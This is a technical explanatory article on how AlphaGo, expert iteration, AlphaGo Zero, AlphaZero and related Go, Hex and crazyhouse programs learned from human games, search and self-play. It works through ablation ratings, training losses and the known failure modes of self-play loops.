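The value network let AlphaGo draw on the RL policy's skill with far less computation. Without it, AlphaGo could have judged a position by having the RL policy play it out 100 times and averaging the results. At about 150 moves per game, that takes 15,000 runs of a large network. Silver and colleagues tested both methods on positions from human games and found that one run of the value network was nearly as accurate. They also reported that it used 15,000 times less computation.

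"Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search" also reports that a value network trained on the RL policy's games worked better in AlphaGo than one trained on the imitation policy's games. This is the clearest evidence that the day of policy-gradient training improved the finished program, but the paper doesn't give the size of the improvement.

Human games still influenced the self-play stage through the imitation policy, which supplied the RL policy's starting weights and shaped most of the positions from which the value network learned.

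### What the component ratings show

The researchers tested what each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing parts and measuring how well the remaining program played. Each version had five seconds per move on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. In some versions, a simple pattern policy, which scored moves by small local arrangements of stones, replaced the policy network. The pattern policy normally supplied only AlphaGo's provisional priors.

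| Source of priors | How the search judged positions | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network | Rollouts only | 2,416 |
| Policy network | Value network only | 2,177 |
| Pattern policy | Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Pattern policy | Value network only | 1,655 |
| Pattern policy | Rollouts only | 1,457 |
| Policy network | No search | 1,517 |

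Removing the value network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474 points, to 2,416. The remaining program contained nothing learned from self-play, because its policy network and rollout policy had both learned from human moves. Imitation and search alone therefore produced a program that won 98% of its games against Crazy Stone, the strongest commercial program in the tournament, rated 1,929. But it was almost 500 points below Fan Hui, while the full program on the same machine was about level with him.

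Those 474 points measure the gain from having a value network at all. The researchers could have trained one without the policy-gradient stage, using games between copies of the imitation policy. The stage contributed only the difference in playing strength between AlphaGo with that network and AlphaGo with the one they used, and they did not publish that difference.

Replacing the policy network with the pattern policy lowered the rating by 813 points. This drop measures the difference between a good imitation of human players and a crude one, because the pattern policy was a slightly richer version of the rollout policy, which had learned from 8 million positions in human games on the Tygem server. Every version in the table relies on human examples, so the table doesn't show their total contribution.

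Turning off the search lowered AlphaGo's rating by 1,373 Elo points. That drop reflects more than the loss of lookahead, because the program uses the value network and the rollouts only during search.

### Why the differences don't add up to percentages

AlphaGo's ratings can't be used to divide its strength into a share from human examples and a share from self-play, mainly because the value of each part depends on which others are present. Starting from the version with the pattern policy and rollouts, adding the value network first gains 620 rating points, and then adding the policy network gains 813. In the opposite order, the policy network gains 959 and the value network 474. The total gain is 1,433 points in either order.

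The relative importance of the rollouts and the value network can even depend on which policy guides the search. With the policy network, removing the rollouts lowered AlphaGo's rating more than removing the value network did (713 points against 474). The order reversed with the pattern policy, where removing the value network lowered the rating by 620 points and removing the rollouts lowered it by 422.

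An Elo rating also has no natural zero. Silver and colleagues fixed their scale by giving Fan Hui his published rating of 2,908. If they had started the scale 1,000 points higher, the differences between ratings would have stayed the same, but the value network's 474 points would have fallen from 16% of AlphaGo's rating to 12%.

Hardware differences also complicate the comparison. The full program used two GPUs for its policy network and six for its value network. The version without a value network used all eight for the policy network, and the faster policy processing hid part of the loss from removing the value network. In a separate test at two seconds per move, cutting the complete program from eight GPUs to one lowered its rating from 2,890 to 2,181, about as much as removing the rollouts did.

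Individual results also sometimes don't match the ratings. The version with the pattern policy, value network and rollouts was rated 560 points above the policy network playing without search, so it should have won about 96% of their games, but it won 52%. They played few games, so the margin of error runs from 35% to 67%, but even 67% is far below the prediction. The ratings are good enough to show that every part helped a great deal, but not to make fine comparisons between the parts.

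### The match against Fan Hui

A version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, played Fan Hui in one formal and one informal game each day from October 5 to 9, 2015. In the formal games, each side had an hour and then three periods of 30 seconds. AlphaGo won all five, one by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. The informal games allowed only the 30-second periods, and AlphaGo won three and lost two. Fan Hui had chosen the time limits and agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

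The larger version was rated 3,140, 232 points above Fan Hui. That lead predicts a win rate of 79%, almost exactly the combined score of eight to two. This is weak confirmation of the ratings because the researchers included those ten games when calculating them.

### What changed before the match with Lee Sedol

For the version that played Lee Sedol five months later, the developers trained the value network on different games. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, these came from the whole program, including search, playing fast games against itself, rather than from the RL policy playing without search. The developers repeated this procedure several times, so each new value network learned from the games of an improved search, much as in expert iteration.

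Training on games played with search addressed a weakness in the original value network, which had learned from games in which neither side looked ahead. That network could rate a position as lost because the RL policy would miss the one sequence that saved it, even if AlphaGo's search would find that sequence easily. Games played with search give results closer to those the program would actually get.

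The developers also made both networks larger, trained them for longer and ran them on 48 of Google's specialized chips (TPUs), which let the program evaluate positions faster. They list no change in the source of the priors, so the network that proposed moves had probably still learned from people.

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul from March 9 to 15, 2016, and all five games ended by resignation, according to the Wikipedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. In the later tournament for the AlphaGo Zero paper, the version that played Lee was rated 3,739, compared with 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui. With a 595-point lead, the stronger version would be expected to win about 97% of games between them. Silver and colleagues did not test the changes separately, so it isn't known how much of the gain came from learning on searched games and how much from larger networks and faster chips.

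## Expert iteration: learning from one's own search

The value network of the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol had already learned from games played with search. Expert iteration trains the network that proposes moves on the search's results too. Anthony and colleagues call this network the apprentice and the search it guides the expert. Their algorithm starts with some initial network and a search built around it, then repeats four steps:

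1. The current network plays games against itself without looking ahead, and the program saves positions from those games.
2. The program runs the search in each saved position and records which moves it favoured.
3. The developers train a new network to predict those moves.
4. The new network takes the old one's place in the search, which makes the search stronger for the next round.

The third step uses the same kind of supervised training that produced AlphaGo's imitation policy, but the training targets come from the system's own search instead of human games. These targets improve whenever the network does, while the quality of human game records is fixed.

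A search can find a strong move in one position, but its result doesn't help in the next game. A trained network can, in a single evaluation, apply what it has learned to a position it has never seen. Expert iteration uses search to discover good moves and trains the network to generalize from them, whereas policy-gradient training relies on the network for both.

Most of the computing time goes into search, because searching a position takes far longer than training on it. The result for each position fits in less than a kilobyte, so many machines can search separately and send their results to one place.

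### The gap between search and network

Progress in each round depends on how much stronger the search is than the network, and on how much of that advantage the next network learns. Suppose a network is rated 1,000 and search adds 400 Elo points. If training closes three quarters of the gap, the next network is rated 1,300. Another round with the same gains brings the rating to 1,600. Progress stops if the search no longer finds better moves, or if the network can't learn them. A longer search widens the gap but produces fewer training examples in the same time, so the strongest search doesn't always produce the best network.

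Search can add less to a network's strength as training goes on. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) gave the same tree search, with 800 simulations per move, to three networks from one training run on the board game Hex. Search added 481 Elo points to a network from early in the run, 244 to one from the middle and 171 to the final one. They used a 9 by 9 board, for which computers have worked out a winning strategy, so the later networks may have had little left to learn. In Go, search still added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's finished network.

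### Older versions of the idea

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's training as an approximate form of policy iteration, citing a 1960 book by Howard. Policy iteration alternates between calculating the value of every position under the current policy and changing the policy to pick the action with the highest value in each position. If the values are exact, the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every position, and better in some unless the old one was already optimal. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) use this property to define a policy improvement operator as any procedure that turns a policy into a better one.

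The basic method assumes that the old policy will make every later move. Tree search can improve those moves too, so one round can improve the policy more. But Go has far too many positions to compute exact values, and a network reproduces the improved policy only approximately, so improvement is no longer guaranteed.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and the AlphaGo Zero paper both showed that the loop worked in practice but did not prove that it would. *Feedback-Based Tree Search for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) noted this gap and proved that a variant of the loop comes close to optimal play. *Dual Policy Iteration* (2018) treats the fast network and the slow search as two players in a mathematical game whose only equilibrium has both playing optimally. The loop could settle at that equilibrium, but a particular network may never reach it.

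#### Asking the teacher about the learner's own positions

Expert iteration also descends from work on imitation. A network that copies an expert learns from positions the expert reached. When it makes a mistake, it may reach a position unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a result that if the network errs with probability ε in the expert's positions, its expected total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, an error rate of 1% over 75 moves allows about 56 extra mistakes, compared with fewer than one if errors did not compound.

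Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), has the learner act and the expert then supply the actions it would have taken in the positions the learner reached. The algorithm adds these actions to the earlier data, retrains the learner and repeats. The performance gap between learner and expert then grows in proportion to uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the gap if the expert takes over afterwards. This is a large improvement when the expert can recover quickly from mistakes.

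A search can analyse any position, whereas few developers could get a strong Go player to comment on hundreds of thousands of a program's positions. Anthony and colleagues note that one version of their algorithm becomes DAgger if the expert never improves.

DAgger measures the learner against a fixed expert, which is of little use if the expert is poor. To address this, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) introduced LOLS in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, an algorithm that scores actions by their results. LOLS lets the learned policy act up to some point, tries every possible action there and plays each one out to the end. The expert finishes some attempts and the learner finishes others.

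Chang and colleagues show why mixing the teacher's play with the learner's matters. If the teacher always plays the first part, the learner never practises recovering from its own mistakes. If a poor teacher always plays the last part, the learner favours actions that suit how the teacher would continue, rather than how it would continue itself. If the learner plays everything, the teacher's knowledge goes unused and the task becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, which is much harder.

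The mixture lets the learner surpass a poor teacher and guarantees that it ends up close to a local optimum, where changing any one decision would not help. There may still be a better policy that requires changing two decisions together. The method also keeps the same teacher throughout, whereas expert iteration replaces it with a stronger one in each round.

### Copying the visit counts instead of the chosen move

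The network can learn from the search in two ways. The simpler target is the move a* that the search chose, which gives the same training cost as imitating a person's move:

−log p(a*|s)

The other target is the visit distribution, the share of simulations that the search spent on each move:

−Σ (n(a)/N) · log p(a|s)

where n(a)/N is that share.

For example, a search might spend 52% of its simulations on move A, 46% on B and 2% on C. One network gives these moves probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, while another gives them 50%, 1% and 49%. With the chosen move as the target, both networks have a loss of 0.69 because both give A 50%. With the visit distribution as the target, the losses are 0.78 and 2.49. The second network's loss is much higher because it gives a bad move, C, the probability that should have gone to a good alternative, B.

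Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict the search's chosen move and another to predict its visit distribution, using the same 100,000 positions. The two were almost equally accurate at predicting the chosen move, but the one trained on visit distributions was about 50 Elo points stronger (±13). They suggest that when two moves are nearly equal, training on visit distributions penalizes the network only lightly for preferring the wrong one, so it can concentrate on positions where the choice matters.

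The visit distribution has another advantage in a loop, because the network's probabilities become the priors for the next search. A network that has learned only the winning moves gives that search little information about which alternatives to explore.

### The Hex experiments

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. One tries to connect the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and the other tries to connect the left and right. The game cannot end in a draw. Anthony and colleagues chose Hex because it has many possible moves and needs long-range planning, as Go does, but is quick to simulate.

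Their first teacher was a Monte Carlo tree search with no neural network. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and judged positions by random rollouts. After the first 100,000 examples, they used DAgger to add three more batches of 100,000, taken from positions the network reached. This raised the network's rating by 120 points. Playing without search, the resulting network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, so a single evaluation by the network was about as good as 10,000 simulations.

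They then used this network to guide the search. The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain version, a lead of about 600 Elo points. Running the network halved the search's speed, but speed mattered much less than the network's guidance. Doubling the plain search's simulations let it win only 56% of games against the version without the extra simulations, a gain of about 40 points.

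#### Against policy-gradient training

The researchers next compared expert iteration with the policy-gradient method that AlphaGo had used. Both started from the network trained to imitate plain tree search, so neither learned from human games. Averaged over five runs, expert iteration produced stronger networks sooner. It improved in every round, and its results varied little between runs. The researchers attribute this stability to the search considering several replies to each move, which makes it less likely to recommend a trick that works only against the current opponent.

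The comparison measured training time by the number of network evaluations. This leaves out the random games played during the search, so it somewhat understates the computation expert iteration used. The comparison also tested only one simple policy-gradient method, so it doesn't show that every such method would do worse than expert iteration.

Expert iteration worked better still when the researchers updated the network more often. One version searched 243,000 new positions before each update. Another searched a tenth as many and reused recent examples, so each improvement reached the search sooner.

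In a longer run, the researchers added a value function once they had about 550,000 positions. Playing enough games with search on both sides to train it would have taken too much computation, so they trained it on fast games that the network played without search. The program with the value function then improved much more than one that continued training without it for the same time. Later networks, playing without search, comfortably beat the search programs used to train earlier ones.

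#### Against MoHex

The final program played MoHex 1.0, one of a family of programs that had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. MoHex used handwritten Hex knowledge, including a procedure that proves some moves inferior so that the search can ignore them.

| MoHex's search | Games won by expert iteration |
|---|---|
| 10,000 iterations per move | 75.3% |
| 100,000 iterations per move | 59.3% |
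| 4 seconds per move, with a solver for endgames | 55.6% |

The expert iteration program used 10,000 search iterations in every match. It took 0.3 seconds to run them, while MoHex took about 0.2 seconds for the same number. In the last match, however, MoHex was more than six times slower than the expert iteration program.

The researchers could not obtain MoHex 2.0, which was about 250 Elo points stronger than version 1.0 on an 11 by 11 board, so these results don't show that their program was the best Hex player of its time. The results do show that the imitation stage doesn't need human examples when a simple search already produces moves good enough to learn from. The researchers say that imitating the simple search wasn't strictly necessary for Hex either, but that it saved a lot of computation early in training.

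### AlphaGo Zero's version of the loop

Silver and colleagues developed the same idea independently and used it to train AlphaGo Zero, starting from a network with random weights. Anthony and colleagues estimate that this took about 100,000 times as much computation as their own training. One network produces both the move probabilities p and the value v, and training minimizes

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

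The first term is the squared error of the predicted value, where z is again the game's result. If the network predicted 0.2, this term is 0.64 after a win and 1.44 after a loss. The second term uses the visit-distribution target, where π(a) is the search's probability for move a. The third term penalizes large weights θ, which helps prevent the network from memorizing games. The constant c is 0.0001.

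Here the program uses search to choose the moves in its games, with 1,600 simulations per move, instead of only to analyse positions from the network's games. The value function therefore learns to predict who wins when both sides look ahead, which avoids the weakness of the original AlphaGo's value network. For the first 30 moves, the program picks each move with a probability proportional to its visit count, so that the games vary. After that it plays the most-visited move.

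Training draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, with both using search, and replaces it if it wins more than 55%. A network of equal strength would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time. Anthony and colleagues left out such a test because it would have taken too long, and found they didn't need it.

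#### Noise in the priors

AlphaGo Zero also adds noise to the priors of the moves in the current position, but not to those deeper in the tree:

prior = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

The noise η is a set of probabilities that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. With AlphaGo Zero's setting of 0.03, most of the noise on an empty board falls on roughly a dozen moves, and each search draws a different set. If a move with a prior of 0.0001 receives a fifth of the noise, its prior rises to 0.05. In the earlier example with AlphaGo's constants, the search would then try the move after about a dozen simulations instead of about 170,000. The search can still drop the move if it is bad.

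The Hex program needed no such noise because its selection formula made the search try every move in the current position at least once.

### How the loop can fail

#### A search that is worse than the network

Imitating the search helps only if the search plays better than the network, and a short search may not. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves whose values are 0, 0 and 1. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so sampling from the network scores 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries the two most probable moves and plays the better one scores 0. Training the network on that choice would make it less likely to play the only good move.

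The same problem appeared in MuZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that learns the rules of a game instead of starting with them. On a 9 by 9 Go board, it failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move. A revised version learned reliably with two simulations per move.

The revised search picks its candidate moves at random according to the network's probabilities. For each move, it draws a random number from a Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the move's probability. The move with the highest total is a fair sample from the network's policy, and the moves with the next highest totals become the other candidates. After evaluating the candidates, the search adds a bonus to each one's total, with larger bonuses for moves of higher value, and plays the move with the highest new total.

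This can't do worse on average than sampling from the network, because the sampled move is always one of the candidates and the bonus can replace it only with a move of higher value. In the three-move example, the good move is among two candidates 49% of the time, so the average result can rise from 0.2 to almost 0.49. *PolarZero* (2025) applies the method outside games, to design components of error-correcting codes.

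#### Moves that the search never tries

If the search never simulates a move, the visit distribution sets that move's training target to zero. Training then lowers the move's prior, which makes the next search even less likely to try it. In the earlier worked example, a search as long as AlphaGo Zero's would end before trying a move with a prior of 0.001. A good move can therefore become less likely in each round even though the program has never tested it.

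Even with noise, the search may not explore such moves enough. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, observed that the search might ignore a good move suggested by noise if its first evaluation was bad. Wu's open-source Go program KataGo therefore forces the search to give any move it has tried at least √(2·P·N) simulations, where P is the move's prior with noise and N is the total number of simulations so far. For a prior of 0.05 and 600 simulations, that is about eight.

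Most moves suggested by noise are bad, so copying the full visit distribution would teach the network to play them. KataGo removes the forced simulations from the training target unless the move proved to be good. In shorter test runs, training without forced simulations and their removal from the target took about 1.25 times as long to reach the same strength.

Another solution is to calculate the target from the moves' estimated values. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* points out that visit counts also react slowly when the search finds a good move late, because the move needs many more simulations before its share of the visits reflects its value. Danihelka and colleagues give each untried move the policy's average value, so that training doesn't penalize a move just because the search hasn't tried it.

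#### Values that are wrong

All of these corrections depend on the search distinguishing good positions from bad ones. If the value function overrates some kind of position, the search will favor moves that lead to it, and the network will learn to play those moves. The results of later games can correct the error, but only if the opponent can exploit it. In self-play, the opponent uses the same network and may overrate the same positions.

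This is one possible explanation for the results in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo's network could compete with top professionals without any search, and the program had improved steadily by playing against itself, but it still lost to opponents trained to exploit it.

Values also remain harder to learn than moves, as they were with human games. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that the shortage of independent game results can slow the value function's training, which in turn slows the policy's improvement. Shorter searches would allow more games and therefore more results, but Wu found that they usually stay too close to the network's priors to teach it much. KataGo runs a full search on a quarter of its turns and a much shorter one on the rest, and it records only the full searches for training. This cut the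 training time needed to reach a given strength by about a quarter.

Oren and colleagues address the errors directly by giving less weight to uncertain estimates. Their method multiplies a move's estimated advantage over the current policy by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the estimate's error and τ² is how much true advantages typically vary. If the two are equal, an apparent advantage of 0.3 counts as 0.15. This improved overall results in experiments that included 9 by 9 Go and chess, but it assumes that errors are as likely to be too high as too low, which is false if the estimates consistently overrate the same positions.

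### Expert iteration without a tree

The search can also work without building a tree. A tree helps only if simulations return to the same positions often enough to collect useful averages, which is difficult when a game has a huge number of moves or random events. *Policy Gradient Search* describes a search that copies the network and trains the copy while choosing a move. Each simulation plays some moves ahead with the copy, evaluates the final position with the value function, and makes those moves more or less likely based on that evaluation. To save time, the search adjusts only the last part of the copy.

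In Hex, this search was on average about 20 Elo points weaker than tree search. It was about 65 points stronger than a simpler search whose simulations always used the unchanged network.

These differences grew during training. Anthony and colleagues trained one program with each kind of search, and the one trained with tree search came out well ahead. The program trained with policy gradient search beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273, a lead of about 55 Elo points. The program trained with the simplest search lost to MoHex by 540 games to 108, a deficit of about 280 points. These two searches had differed by about 65 points, but the programs trained with them differed by about 335, and both programs were still improving when training ended.

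## Go and chess with the human games removed

Every version of AlphaGo that beat a professional up to January 2017 had first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero used none, but DeepMind changed several other things at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the human games had contributed by comparing it with the earlier versions.

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, and trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues played the two programs against each other under the same conditions as Lee Sedol's match in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0, using 4 TPUs against AlphaGo Lee's 48.

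AlphaGo Zero showed that a Go program can become superhuman without human games. Its success is much weaker evidence about how much those games had helped or hindered AlphaGo Lee, because the two programs had different designs. AlphaGo Lee used separate policy and value networks, handcrafted inputs and rollouts. AlphaGo Zero used one network and no rollouts, and its inputs were only the stones on the board and their recent history. Its network was also a newer type, a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it.

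Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the network design by training four networks on the same self-play games. Switching to a residual network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A player with a 1,200-point lead is expected to lose one game in a thousand, so the new design alone could have produced a score close to 100–0.

### The same network trained on human games

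In a second experiment in the AlphaGo Zero paper, the researchers trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on the KGS games and let it play with search. It predicted 60.4% of the human moves in the test positions, compared with 57.0% for AlphaGo's 2016 network. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play.

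AlphaGo Zero won even though it was worse at predicting human moves and, more surprisingly for a program that evaluates positions so well, the winners of professional games. The likely reason is that the winner of a human game depends on the mistakes people go on to make. If a player can win from a position only by finding a long and difficult sequence, a network trained on human results correctly predicts that many players will fail. AlphaGo Zero learned from games in which both sides searched, so it can evaluate the same position as a win.

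The researchers never trained the human-trained network further through self-play, so the experiment compares imitation plus search with the full self-play loop. It shows that imitation stops at a lower level, but not what would have happened if they had started the same loop from the human-trained network. They had also tuned the search settings for AlphaGo Zero's own play, which may have put the human-trained player at a small disadvantage.

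### AlphaGo Master

AlphaGo Master learned first from human games and then from self-play. Silver and colleagues describe it as having the same network architecture, reinforcement learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. Its 60–0 record against top professionals shows that a program can start from human games and still become far stronger than the best humans.

AlphaGo Master was weaker than AlphaGo Zero. In DeepMind's tournament, with five seconds per move and the same hardware, Master was rated 4,858 and Zero 5,185. With a 327-point lead, Zero would be expected to win 87% of their games. In a separate 100-game match with two-hour time controls, Zero won 89.

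Master differed from Zero in several ways, so human habits may not explain why Master was weaker. It kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted inputs, which might help a network early on but limit what it learns later. It also kept the rollouts, which had been valuable in 2016, when the value network was weaker. Once the network's estimates were very good, averaging them with the results of fast, poor play could make them less accurate.

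Network size may have differed too. The AlphaGo Zero that beat Master was a second, larger version, with 40 residual blocks instead of 20, and it trained for 40 days and played 29 million games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) state in a footnote to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that Master and Zero both ultimately trained for 100 times as long as a run that took eight hours to pass AlphaGo Lee. That would be about 33 days, fairly close to Zero's 40, so the two may have trained for similar periods. But the figure is round and covers both programs, so their training times could still have differed by a week or two.

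The gap of 327 points is also only about half of the 600 points that each of the two changes in network design added. Any of these differences might explain the gap, and starting from human games might have had no effect or even helped.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean test would compare a program trained from random weights with one trained from weights learned by imitating human games. Everything else would be the same, including the network, inputs, search, number of self-play games and number of training steps. The researchers would need several runs of each, because two runs with identical settings can end at different strengths. They would also have to keep training until neither program was improving, because an early comparison would almost always favour the one that began with imitation.

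Some settings should be tuned separately for each network. A network trained on human games starts with confident priors and may need more noise to try unfamiliar moves, while a randomly initialized network already spreads its probability widely. The comparison should also count the compute used in the imitation stage. The programs should play outside opponents, because ratings from games between closely related programs can be misleading.

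The well-known open replications cover only one side of this comparison, training without human games. Leela Zero in Go and Leela Chess Zero set out to reproduce DeepMind's method, which starts from random play. KataGo also begins with random weights and uses no existing games, according to *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements* (Wang, Preuss and Plaat, 2020). The example of a human start followed by self-play, with little else changed, comes from crazyhouse.

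### CrazyAra after a million games against itself

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crazyhouse*, Czech (2019) took a CrazyAra network trained on human games and trained it further by self-play. The program played about a million games, averaging 800 simulations per move, over 18 days on three GPUs, with some interruptions. Czech updated the network 50 times, and each new version beat the previous one in a test match.

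Tests against the previous version can exaggerate progress, so Czech also ran a tournament of 2,750 games among every fifth version or so, starting from random openings:

| Updates by self-play | Elo points above the human-trained network |
|---|---|
| 5 | 150 |
| 10 | 228 |
| 19 | 281 |
| 30 | 334 |
| 45 | 369 |
| 50 | 349 |

The margins of error are about 30 points, so the apparent drop at the end may be chance. A lead of 369 points means winning about 89% of games against the network that had only copied people. The first five updates produced 40% of that gain with less than a tenth of the positions. A human-trained network probably makes many errors that a short search can expose, and these take the least training to correct.

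The improved program then played 100 games against a newer version of the crazyhouse Stockfish, winning 61, drawing 3 and losing 36. The games started from 50 openings that an expert had picked to be fairly even, and each program played both sides of every opening. The human-trained CrazyAra had lost all ten of its games to Stockfish, but it had run on a laptop processor. This time CrazyAra had a GPU and examined 7,000 to 10,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 6.7 million. The better score therefore reflects better hardware as well as self-play, so the tournament is a better measure of what self-play added.

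Czech also tracked 42 openings through the run. Two forms of the Italian Game, the most popular openings among human players, quickly fell out of use because White won them so often. The Sicilian Defence became fairly common, and Czech suggests that this may be partly because the network had learned little about it from the human games. At least in the openings, self-play could overturn what the network had learned by imitation when game results contradicted it.

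No matching run started from random weights. Czech proposes one as future work, to find out how many self-play games it would take to reach the level of the human-trained network. That number would measure how much self-play the 569,537 human crazyhouse games replaced.

A program can avoid a random start without human games. Wang and colleagues describe a cold-start problem, in which the untrained network's values are close to random, so the first searches produce poor training examples. They used random rollouts to replace or supplement the network's values for the first five rounds of training. Another aid, RAVE, credits a move with the results of simulations in which it was played later, so the search collects statistics faster. With such aids, programs reached significantly higher ratings in Othello, Connect Four and Gobang on 6 by 6 boards. These games are far simpler than Go, but the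 result suggests that an imitation stage helps partly just by supplying initial values that are better than random.

### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

AlphaZero applied a slightly simplified version of AlphaGo Zero's method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), training a separate network for each. All three started from random play with nearly identical settings. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours and the shogi program Elmo after less than two. It then played 100 games against each, with one minute per move:

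| Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Elmo (shogi) | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero after three days (Go) | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish ran 64 threads with only 1 GB of memory for storing positions, so the match may understate its strength. Even so, AlphaZero had clearly reached the level of the best chess programs, which had been superhuman for years.

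AlphaZero shows that the result in Go was not specific to that game. Silver and colleagues had expected the method to suit chess and shogi less well, because their rules are less uniform across the board and include long-range moves. But AlphaZero's opponents, Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, relied on evaluation rules that people had designed and tuned. Neither was a network trained on human games, so the matches don't measure what training on human games first would have added to AlphaZero.

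### Time, computation and final strength

#### Time

On DeepMind's hardware, starting from human games would probably have saved less than a day of self-play, since AlphaGo Zero overtook the human-trained player in less than a day. This assumes that self-play from the human-trained network would have improved as fast as AlphaGo Zero did from the same strength. With imitation training included, the human start might even have taken longer, because the training that reached 60.4% accuracy ran for 72 hours, although a shorter run might have been nearly as good.

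Training on human games first saves much more time when hardware is limited. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), AlphaZero needed about 20 million games of chess to become superhuman. It could play them in four hours because it had 5,000 TPUs. Czech's three GPUs played a million games in 18 days, so 20 million would take them almost a year. By comparison, CrazyAra's imitation stage took a day and a half.

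#### Computation

The saving in computation looks larger than the saving in time. If a game lasts 150 moves and each search takes 0.4 seconds, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would take one machine about nine years, playing one game at a time. The first of the three days of training accounts for about three of those years, and starting from human games might have made most of that work unnecessary. Imitation takes far less computation because it needs no search to produce its training targets.

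However, the saving is a smaller share of the total when training lasts longer. One day is a third of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run but only a fortieth of its 40-day run.

Better methods have greatly reduced the computation needed to train from a random start. Czech compares two open Go programs, ELF OpenGo and KataGo. ELF OpenGo beat top professionals 20–0 after about two weeks of training on 2,000 GPUs, while KataGo trained on 27 GPUs for 19 days. KataGo's developer reported that it was stronger than ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation. Some of the improvements were specific to Go, but none of them used human games. Skipping the first third of a run would have reduced the computation by a factor of only 1.5.

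#### Final strength

None of these experiments shows that starting from human games raised or lowered the final strength of a program that then trained through long self-play. AlphaGo Master's defeat is consistent with a lower limit on its strength, but the other differences explain it equally well. CrazyAra was probably still improving when its run ended, and there was no matching run from a random start to compare it with.

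There is some reason to expect the effect of starting from human games to fade. AlphaGo Zero trained only on its latest 500,000 games, so its 29 million games of self-play replaced the training data more than fifty times. If a program trained this way had started from human games, those games would influence later training only through the network's weights and the games it played with them.

Human games could still have a lasting influence on the network. Good moves that people rarely play would start with low priors, and the self-play loop can keep those priors low. Training on human games could also have a lasting benefit, because the network would learn about positions that self-play seldom reaches.

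### Why a random start works in these games

A randomly initialized network has no information about good moves, but it can learn from its first games because board games provide several things that many other tasks lack.

The program has the exact rules of the game, so its search can compute which position follows each move and determine who won when a game ends. Even with a useless value function, a search close to the end of a game can therefore find real wins and losses. The network learns to judge these late positions first. Searches that start a few moves earlier can then use those judgments, and reliable values gradually spread back towards the opening.

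Every game also ends with a result, however badly the players play. Go needed stricter scoring rules to ensure this. Under the rules that people use, a game that stops before the players have settled their boundaries may have no well-defined score, and random players rarely settle them. AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a winner for any final board. A game also ended after 722 moves if neither side had stopped it earlier.

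Czech found that AlphaZero's usual amount of randomness in the first 30 turns was a problem in crazyhouse, where so many moves are blunders that a random one often decided the game. The network could then learn little from the outcome about the position it was evaluating. Czech reduced the randomness in moves chosen after a search and instead varied the openings by sampling a few moves directly from the network.

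Self-play also supplies an opponent of equal strength at every stage. If a beginner played only against a champion, it would lose practically every game, and the results would not distinguish its better moves from its worse ones. The result of a game that either side is equally likely to win provides one bit of information, while the result of a game with a 1% chance of winning provides 0.08 bits on average. When a program plays itself, every decisive game has a winner, so there is always some success to reinforce.

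The games are also fast to simulate. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had taken an hour, as a quick game between people might, playing them one after another would have taken about 560 years. A program can play many games at once, at whatever speed its processors allow, and losing does no harm.

These conditions were enough for superhuman play, but they don't guarantee perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites Zhou and Riis's argument that programs of this kind can become champions without becoming true experts. The problem is greatest in impartial games, such as Nim, where both players have the same moves available. Perfect play there can depend on a mathematical property of the whole position, and wins and losses may give a program too little information about that property. The paper also cites Trudeau and Bowling's finding that self-play can give the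 network too little training on important positions deep in the game when it always begins from the opening position.

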